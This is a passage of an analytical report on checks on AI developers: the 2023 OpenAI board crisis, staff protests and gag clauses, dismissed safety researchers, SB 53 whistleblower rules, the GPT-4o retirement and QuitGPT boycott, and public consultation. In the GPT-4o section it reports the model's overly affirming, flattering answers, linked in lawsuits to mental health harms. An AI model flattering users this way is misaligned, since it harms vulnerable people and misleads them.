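Trust and safety also overlap, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe the chief executive about whether a model needs a safety review.

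### Why the threat to leave was credible

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, but real authority depended on staff, computers and money that it did not control. Microsoft had the computers, the money, and a licence to use OpenAI's technology and turn it into products, so it could have carried on much of OpenAI's work if it had the researchers.

An employee who quits normally loses her colleagues, her project and often some of her shares. Microsoft offered to take the whole team at once, and Scott publicly promised that week to match their pay. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Inshorts' *Microsoft spurred $25-bn plan in 24 hrs to absorb OpenAI* puts the figure at $25 billion. Even the lower figure comes to about $32 million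 for each of the 770 employees, so Microsoft presumably planned to replace their shares as well as their salaries.

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell those shares at a planned company valuation of $86 billion. Jones (2023), in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*, reported that the crisis had put the sale in doubt. OpenAI finally held it in February 2024.

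Suppose an employee's shares would be worth *V* if Altman returned. If she stays under a new chief executive, they keep that value with probability *q* and otherwise become worthless. If she leaves, she gives them up, and her new employer gives her shares worth *M*. Assuming her salary is the same either way, she does better by leaving if

*M* > *qV*

Suppose *V* is $2 million and *q* is one half, so staying is worth $1 million on average. If another company offers her $500,000 in shares, she should stay, and the board can ignore her threat to quit, but she should leave if Microsoft offers the full $2 million.

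If enough of her colleagues leave that *q* falls to one fifth, staying is worth only $400,000, less than even the $500,000 offer. In Granovetter's terms, Microsoft's offer and the threat to the share sale both lowered her threshold.

Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage. Even if half of the 747 signatories had been bluffing, OpenAI would have lost nearly half its staff.

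The offer also weakened the argument for letting OpenAI collapse. A director might have thought the world was safer without the company if its researchers scattered, but if they moved to Microsoft together, they would build similar models for a business that no nonprofit controlled. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

### Could any nonprofit board have beaten its investors?

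OpenAI's board was about as well protected from investors as a board can be. No shareholder could vote it out, three of the four directors who dismissed Altman had no shares, and the directors had a legal duty to put the mission first. Yet within five days they gave in to Microsoft, which had no vote, and agreed to reinstate him. It is hard to see how a board with weaker legal protection could make such a dismissal stick.

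Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, writing that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

Microsoft's conduct over the weekend complicates this account. The company tried to get Altman reinstated until late on Sunday, but Nadella then said publicly that he would work with Shear. He denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return, and there is no public evidence that he threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. He seems to have wanted mainly to keep the researchers together and away from competitors. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him as saying that Microsoft "wanted to hang on to the band".

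If the staff had accepted the dismissal, Microsoft would have had much less reason to offer them all jobs. Microsoft's money mattered so much because it gave hundreds of unhappy employees somewhere to go. The crisis is therefore strong evidence that a board can't defy its main investor and its staff together, but weak evidence about a board opposed only by its investor. Musk's lawsuit didn't settle how far Microsoft was responsible.

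### Did the board defeat itself?

The board made mistakes that had little to do with investors. It announced that Brockman would stay without making sure he would. It expressed "the utmost confidence" in Murati and replaced her two days later. Sutskever misjudged the employees' reaction, even though he worked with them every day. He said in his deposition that he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

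The board's silence did even more damage. Nadella said he could not get a clear answer about what Altman had done, and suspected jealousy. Scott emailed colleagues on Sunday morning that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman, according to Internal Tech Emails (2026). Staff complained in their letter that the board had given them no written evidence. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", but the directors were offering only one vague sentence in reply.

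The board had a good reason for secrecy before the vote. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". The board could not seek support from Microsoft or senior staff in advance without risking that Altman would be warned.

That reason no longer applied by Friday afternoon, so the directors could have published a few specific examples, such as the dispute over the safety review. They may have held back to protect Murati, their main source. By Monday she had signed the letter against them, and they could no longer count on her to confirm their account if Altman denied it.

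The board would probably have done much better with a successor whom researchers respected, a short account of the evidence, and a call to Nadella just before the announcement. We can't know whether that would have been enough, because nobody can say how many employees would have believed the evidence or cared about it. Most of them had never dealt with Altman as a director did, and to them the company seemed to be doing extremely well.

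### Were the staff defending their company or their shares?

Employees had good non-financial reasons to object. Three outsiders and one colleague had removed the head of a thriving company, refused to explain why, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. One director had reportedly said that destroying the company could serve its mission. The employees' letter also asked for new independent directors, so they weren't asking for Altman to run the company without oversight.

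Sutskever is the best evidence for this view. He had written the case against Altman and voted to remove him, so he can't have signed because he thought Altman had done nothing wrong. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt. He owned shares that were worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. But he said he had not worried during the crisis about losing them, and he had already put them at risk by voting for the dismissal.

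Murati signed even though she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. People could have signed without having confidence in him, because they thought his return was the only way to keep the company together.

The case that employees' shares mattered is also strong. Many employees were probably weeks away from the largest payment of their lives, and Altman's return was the surest way to save it. People can sincerely believe that what is good for their shares is good for the mission, so their statements about their motives are weak evidence.

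But 97% of the staff signed, and recent recruits probably had few shares they could sell, so many who signed must have had other reasons, such as loyalty to their colleagues, hope of selling shares later, or reluctance to be one of the 23 who had not signed. Toner said in 2024 that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that some were afraid to go against him.

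Signing was also a much smaller commitment than leaving. The employees wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and the board gave in before anyone had to follow through. We don't know how many would have moved to Microsoft.

The two motives are hard to separate because an employee who cared only about the company would have wanted Altman back, and so would one who cared only about her shares. A list of who signed, when, and how many shares each person could sell would help. If people with nothing to sell signed as early as those with millions at stake, the pending sale probably wasn't the main motive. OpenAI presumably has most of those records, but it has not published them.

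## When do staff force a developer to change course?

OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in November 2023 by threatening to leave together. Staff have succeeded much less often when they opposed their own managers. The table covers the main cases at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI since 2018.

| Protest | Demand | Numbers | Method | Management's response | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
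| Google, 2018 | End work on Project Maven | About 4,000 signatures | Petition, about a dozen resignations | Let the contract lapse, pledged not to build AI weapons | Google removed the pledge in 2025 |
| Google, 2024 | End a cloud contract with Israel | Dozens | Sit-ins | Dismissed about 50 people | None; the contract continued |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Let former staff criticise the company | A handful of former staff | Refusing to sign, talking to the press | Withdrew the terms within a week | Former staff kept their shares and could speak |
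| Microsoft, 2024–25 | End Israeli military contracts | Over 1,000 signatures | Petition, interrupted speeches, a camp, a sit-in | Dismissed protesters, later cut some services to one military unit | Partial; other contracts continued |
| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified Pentagon work | Over 600 signatures | Letter | Signed the contract | None so far |
| Google DeepMind, from May 2026 | Union recognition and limits on military work | 1,000 to 1,200 staff covered | Legal claim for recognition | Declined, then joined mediated talks | Undecided |
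| Google DeepMind, autumn 2026 | End a lifetime ban on criticism | Two resignations, protests by some colleagues | Publicity | Dropped the ban for new staff, promised not to enforce it against leavers | Existing contracts not yet changed |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Protect outside audits and open debate | Three dismissed researchers | Public letter | Agreed with the aims, defended the dismissals | None known |

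### Google gave way in 2018 but not in 2026

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. In June 2018, after staff petitioned against the work and some resigned, Google said it would not renew its contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's.

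Google's leaders kept the right to rewrite the principles, and in February 2025 they removed the pledge. The Next Web reports that Google also fired the leaders of the AI ethics team it had built after the protest.

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting the limits that Anthropic wanted on military use of its models. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon agreement anyway. In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although more than 600 employees had asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the permitted uses included mission planning and weapons targeting.

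Nearly 5% of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company, supported the 2018 petition, compared with about 0.3% for the 2026 letter. Google also had more to lose by refusing in 2026, because the government had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after that company turned down similar terms.

### What makes a protest expensive to ignore

Staff can rarely overrule managers, but they can make a decision cost more than it is worth. A DeepMind researcher described staff leverage in much this way to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. Suppose *n* employees object, each leaves with probability *p* if management refuses, and each departure costs the company *c*. Bad publicity costs *b*, and giving in costs *V*. Managers who care only about money give in if

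*npc* + *b* > *V*

Google told staff that Maven was worth $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that executives hoped it would later bring in much more. If 1% of the 4,000 signatories had left and each departure had cost Google $500,000, the total would have been $20 million. One percent of the 2026 signatories is six people. Losing them would cost $60 million even at $10 million each, which is probably far less than a long fight with the US government would cost.

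The value of *p* rises when an employee has a good offer from a competitor and falls when she would lose shares by leaving. Owning shares that she can't sell also discourages her from protesting, since a public fight could reduce their value. Anthropic's stock market listing should therefore make its staff more independent once they are free to sell their shares.

Scarce skills raise *c*. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind has gone years without layoffs and that its managers worry a lot about researchers leaving. But current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. Both accounts are plausible, because Google can replace most of its staff more easily than its best AI researchers.

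As AI does more of the work, *c* should fall. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union in place before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too. For a while, though, automation could raise *c* for a few people. If one engineer directs work that used to need a whole team, losing her is a bigger problem.

### Microsoft and the power of a leak

Microsoft's staff protested for more than a year against its contracts with the Israeli military. They interrupted executives' speeches, camped at the company's headquarters and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed four people over the camp and the sit-in alone. In May 2025 the company said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

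That August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a new review, and in September it cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting. Microsoft kept its contracts with the rest of the Israeli military.

The protesters had kept the issue in public view, but the new evidence seems to have made Microsoft change course. Some of it came from leaked company documents and people inside Microsoft. A few employees who passed on information may therefore have achieved more than the larger group who protested openly, though the journalists' story might have drawn less interest without the protests.

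Microsoft could also enforce its own terms, which forbade using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Google was in a weaker position with Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion cloud contract that it and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. Breese reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting down the services or denying them to particular government bodies, so Google had already given up the right its staff were asking managers to use.

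### Paying staff to stay silent

A company can reduce leaks and public criticism by using contracts that require staff to stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. If they refused, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned. It could also exclude former staff from the sales where they could turn their shares into cash.

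Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then found Altman's signature on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI had dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

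Meeting this demand cost the company much less than giving up a contract would have. The demand also united the staff, because almost everyone leaves eventually. A company competing for researchers can't easily defend a clause that applicants have read about in the news.

Google DeepMind had a similar dispute two years later. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal. She resigned in October and publicly criticised the company, despite a lifetime ban on such criticism in her contract.

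Her colleagues then checked their own contracts. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google dropped the restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. An executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. That promise helps, but a cautious employee would want it in her contract, because a later executive might not keep it. Steinhorn reports that the company is considering changing the old contracts.

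### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

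Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), she said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She said she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Balesni, who worked on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. The three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Balesni believes the company fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

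OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that broke clear policies on sensitive information and went beyond sharing it with an outside evaluator. It did not say which policies the three researchers had broken or what information they had mishandled. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the researchers' safety work and agreed with their recommendations, including placing outside auditors in the company.

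These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because someone whose job is to talk to an auditor can still tell the auditor too much. But the researchers also wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the investigation. If so, Korbak is less likely to have broken a clear rule. Wang's case may have a separate explanation, since the dispute over the email had no obvious connection with METR.

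OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the details private, but it could show them to an independent reviewer. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee could ask for such a review, but there is no public evidence that it has.

The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI was right about all three people. Their colleagues don't know exactly what the company objected to, so anyone worried about their job is safest telling outside evaluators as little as possible.

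### What California's whistleblower law covers

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, extends whistleblower protection to some of those risks.

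SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop such an employee from reporting a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix it, and may not punish her for doing so. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

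If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

SB 53 has large gaps. It doesn't protect contractors, or employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, although other California laws protect them if they report lawbreaking. It protects the employees it does cover only when they report a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic risk, which means roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone worried about a smaller danger must rely on other laws.

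The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an employee who objects to a legal Pentagon contract would get little help. SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators either. Korbak, for example, probably couldn't rely on it for anything he told METR. He would have a better case if he had reported a catastrophic danger to his managers and could show that the report contributed to his dismissal.

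### Do staff protect the mission or themselves?

Some of the protesters put their principles ahead of their own interests. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, Liguori gave up her job and risked a lawsuit, and the people who resigned over Maven gained nothing financially from stopping it. Staff also see problems before outsiders do. Outsiders often can't find out whether a company ignored its researchers' warnings unless one of those researchers tells them.

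However, staff also have interests of their own. The fight over OpenAI's exit agreements protected employees' shares as well as their freedom to speak. In WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, a union official describes the DeepMind campaign as an effort to hold Google to its own ethical standards on AI. But Steinhorn reports that the organisers are also concerned about AI replacing researchers. That concern is partly about their own jobs, which is reasonable but has little to do with military AI.

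Even sincere staff may not speak for the public. Many people think a democracy's army should have the best available AI. Nobody elected Google's engineers or its executives to decide the matter, but the executives at least answer to shareholders and the law for the contracts they sign.

None of the large protests in the table asked a company to delay a model. Most employees lose little when their company refuses one customer, while a long delay could reduce the value of everyone's shares. Bot Mutiny reports that the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had posted in September in favour of slowing development or about other safety concerns, but a company can ignore a few individuals much more easily than a workforce. Staff seem to be a useful check on whom a developer sells to and how it treats critics, but I see much less reason to expect them to resist a reckless release that would make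 them rich.

### From one victory to a right to decide

The Maven protesters got the decision they wanted but gained no say in the next one. Staff can keep a right to decide only if managers need someone else's consent to take it away. The union campaign at Google DeepMind is the most serious attempt by staff at a leading developer to get such a right.

The demands of DeepMind staff seeking union recognition include restoring the weapons pledge, creating an independent ethics body, and letting each employee refuse projects on moral grounds. In a vote of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% supported seeking recognition, but Nolan notes that the staff as a whole had not voted. Google declined in May to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*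 (2026).

The talks failed to produce an agreement. On November 12, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition in Britain. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that the unions want the committee to confirm they have enough support for a ballot, whose result Google would have to respect. A union official said managers had treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith.

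A new British law has also made recruiting easier by giving unions a right of access to workplaces. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google will let a different union, Prospect, recruit staff at its UK offices.

Winning the ballot would not secure most of the campaign's aims. DeepMind argues that the unions could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts the company accepts. That is broadly right, because when the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, British law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions could bargain over anything else only if Google agreed.

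The staff could strike to get that agreement. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that companies can't withstand a strike. But British law mainly protects strikes over working conditions, so the unions would have stronger legal protection striking for an employee's right to refuse military work than striking against the Pentagon contract itself.

An individual right to refuse would let employees avoid work they object to, but Google could give that work to someone else. The right would stop a project only if Google couldn't find enough willing people with the necessary skills. An ethics body could do more if it had a veto and Google's managers could neither appoint its members nor abolish it. Otherwise, Google could get rid of it as easily as it removed the weapons pledge.

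Anthropic's staff have a vote on a disputed board seat. The vote is attached to a class of shares, so the company can't remove it just by changing its website. But the vote gives staff no direct say over a military contract or the release of a model.

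## What power do users and the public have?

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have no vote, unlike Anthropic's staff, who have a limited one. Users can leave or complain, which Hirschman called exit and voice, and companies occasionally ask for their opinion. People who never use these products can't leave them, so they can only complain or give an opinion when asked.

### Complaining: how GPT-4o came back

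On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, from the app. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no transition period. Many users complained that the new model was colder and less creative. The next day Sam Altman said OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. Free users didn't get it back, but by August 12 every paying user could choose it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

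*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the protest on X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. The protesters on X were probably a small part of the unhappy users, but OpenAI itself said it had responded to a subset of its paying customers. Giving in also cost OpenAI little, because other companies' software was still using GPT-4o through its servers. OpenAI mainly had to put the model back in ChatGPT's model menu and pay to run it.

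Users won GPT-4o back only temporarily. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) records that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which model the user had picked. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, so the "plenty of notice" was 15 days. A petition against the removal soon had 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*, but this time OpenAI did not change its mind.

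In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That makes the group sound smaller than it was, because free users couldn't choose the model. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its roughly 900 million weekly users, up to 900,000 people were still choosing it, or nearly 2% of its 50 million subscribers.

*OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (OECD, 2026), a summary in an incident database, attributes the model's retirement to eight lawsuits alleging that its overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits, but they may have made the company less willing to bring the model back a second time.

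Because of the complaints, paying users kept GPT-4o for six more months. OpenAI says the complaints also led it to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and add more settings for tone. But they didn't make OpenAI more cautious. In April 2025 it had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and shortly before GPT-5's launch it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to detect signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Many protesters wanted the warmth that may have made the model risky for other people. A director elected by ChatGPT's most devoted users might well have voted to keep that warmth.

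### Leaving: the campaign to quit ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, began in early 2026 after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting President Trump. Organisers claimed about 17,000 sign-ups at first, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign grew much faster at the end of February, when OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon and Anthropic refused similar terms.

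By March 2, organisers of the ChatGPT boycott claimed that 1.5 million people had "taken action" (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Their count later rose to 2.5 million and then to 4.5 million. According to Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, so it could include people who still paid OpenAI.

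The organisers gave a more useful estimate in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They said they had directly caused over 200,000 cancelled subscriptions. That would be about 0.4% of the more than 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported in the same period. If each paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose about $4 million a month.

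| | Organisers' claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People involved | 4.5 million | No independent count |
| Uninstalls | Up almost 600% | Up 295% in a day on February 28 in the US |
| Cancelled subscriptions | Over 200,000 | No independent count |
| OpenAI's value | Down $1.5 billion | No public share price; investors valued it at $852 billion in March |

The figures for measured uninstalls come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app activity. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) also reports that ChatGPT's US downloads fell 13% that Saturday, while Claude's rose 51%. ChatGPT's daily US users also fell 13%, but much of that was probably the usual weekend dip, since the number was only 2% lower than a week earlier.

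The surge in departures lasted weeks rather than months. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, found that American uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9 to 15, at about 200% above average. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to 5. Futurism reports that uninstalls were up 413% on the previous year in March and 132% in April, which makes the effect look longer. But ChatGPT also had far more users to lose. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, its weekly users grew from about 400 million in February 2025 to 900 million a year later, or 2.25 times as many. Dividing the growth in uninstalls by the growth in users gives

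March: 5.13 / 2.25 ≈ 2.3

April: 2.32 / 2.25 ≈ 1.0

By this rough estimate, a typical user was more than twice as likely to delete the app in March as a year earlier, but no more likely in April.

The effect on market share lasted longer, though the boycott was only one cause. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of American chatbot app use fell from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 13.1%. Fortune (2026) reported in early February, before the Pentagon agreement, that ChatGPT was losing market share to Gemini and Grok. Anthropic was also launching products and advertising heavily. eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* dates the steepest rise in new Claude subscribers to late January and February, mostly before OpenAI signed the agreement. Many of these subscribers may have liked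 Claude or Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon without being angry at OpenAI.

Claude kept its new customers. Card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) show about 75% more paying consumers in June than in January. ChatGPT also kept growing, and its app passed one billion monthly users in May.

OpenAI kept the agreement but changed its wording. Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed" to announce it, and said OpenAI would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Employees and the press criticised the deal too, so the change can't be credited to the boycott alone. The boycott's organisers had also asked OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to tech industry political groups.

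The boycott may have helped Anthropic more than it hurt OpenAI. A company that turns down a contract on principle usually gains nothing to offset the loss, but Anthropic gained customers while it was fighting the government. If executives expect that to happen again, they will think they have less to lose by refusing.

### Why is it so easy to leave and so hard to hurt the company?

Switching chatbots is easy for most people. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June and found that four in five had tried a second assistant. About 43% deliberately used different assistants for different tasks. Someone who already has Claude on her phone can join a boycott of ChatGPT in a minute, but she can switch back just as easily.

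However, losing their heaviest users would hurt developers most, and those users rarely leave. Apptopia found that almost none of the heaviest users of chatbot apps stop using them in a given month, compared with about half of casual users. Casual users who quit in protest are therefore hard to distinguish from the many who would have stopped anyway. Most ChatGPT users also pay nothing. When they leave, OpenAI loses some advertising income but saves the cost of answering their questions.

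A business customer has much more leverage than an individual subscriber because one decision can move thousands of accounts. QuitGPT's organisers say that someone at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year. About 4,200 people paying $20 a month for ChatGPT would spend that much. Those subscribers would have to coordinate their cancellations, while the university's managers could cancel alone when the contract allowed it.

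Business customers brought in more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, and the company expected them to match consumers by the end of the year. Businesses can negotiate over price, data and support, while individuals accept standard terms. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, business and education customers could still use it in their customised chatbots until April 3, seven weeks after individuals lost it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

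A large customer mostly uses this leverage in its own interest. It wants reliable models, low prices and advance notice of changes. It might press a developer to fix a danger that could embarrass or harm its business, but it has little reason to ask for a delay that mainly protects other people. The Pentagon, for example, used its leverage to ask for fewer restrictions.

### Consultation before 2025

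A company that consults the public chooses the question, whom to ask and what to do with the answers. In Google's best-known attempt, in March 2019, it named eight outsiders, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company, to an ethics council that would advise it on subjects such as facial recognition. The council had no veto. More than 2,000 employees demanded that Google remove one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on April 4, after nine days. The public had no part in choosing the members or in the decision to close the council.

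From 2009, Facebook, now Meta, let its users vote on its policies, and the result was binding if 30% of them took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish this system. About 669,000 people voted on the proposal in December, 88% of them against the changes. Turnout was far below the 30% threshold, which was by then around 300 million people, and Facebook abolished the votes.

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, has real but narrow authority to judge whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law. In its first five decisions, in January 2021, the board overruled the company four times. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former officials. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members, and it pays for the board through a trust.

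Meta's Oversight Board can only advise the company on general policy. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later complained that Meta had acted hastily and outside its normal procedure. A 2024 board case about an altered video of President Biden led Meta to label more AI-generated content, but the board has no say over how Meta trains or releases its models.

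In May 2023 OpenAI launched a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. It received nearly 1,000 applications and gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for people to agree on rules for AI. One team asked Americans to help write guidelines for how a chatbot should answer questions about medical advice, vaccines and wars. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to be binding on its decisions. In January 2024 it set up a small team to build on them.

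Anthropic ran a more direct experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to criticise and compare its own answers. The two organisations asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, what principles an AI should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes on each other's statements.

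Researchers removed duplicates, left out statements that divided the participants, and turned the rest into a public constitution. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a research model on each version and found that the two were about equally capable, but the model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test.

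Anthropic kept Claude's existing constitution instead of adopting the public one, but added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3 in March 2024. In January 2026 it published a completely new constitution, written by its own staff with comments from outside experts.

### What OpenAI asked in 2025

OpenAI next consulted the public about its Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English, and OpenAI selected them for a range of ages, backgrounds and experience with AI.

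Participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests that OpenAI had chosen because people might disagree about the best answer. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices, but didn't vote on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the responses two at a time, random rankings would have matched half the time, so 80% is good but leaves plenty of disagreement. The rankings differed most on politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

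Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The reviewers were less willing to change the highest-ranking rules, which users and other companies cannot override. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

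### Is consultation mainly good publicity?

Sherry Arnstein argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that inviting people's opinions is tokenism if nothing ensures that those opinions will count. On that view, OpenAI and Anthropic gained a reputation for listening but gave up no power, because both could have ignored every opinion they received.

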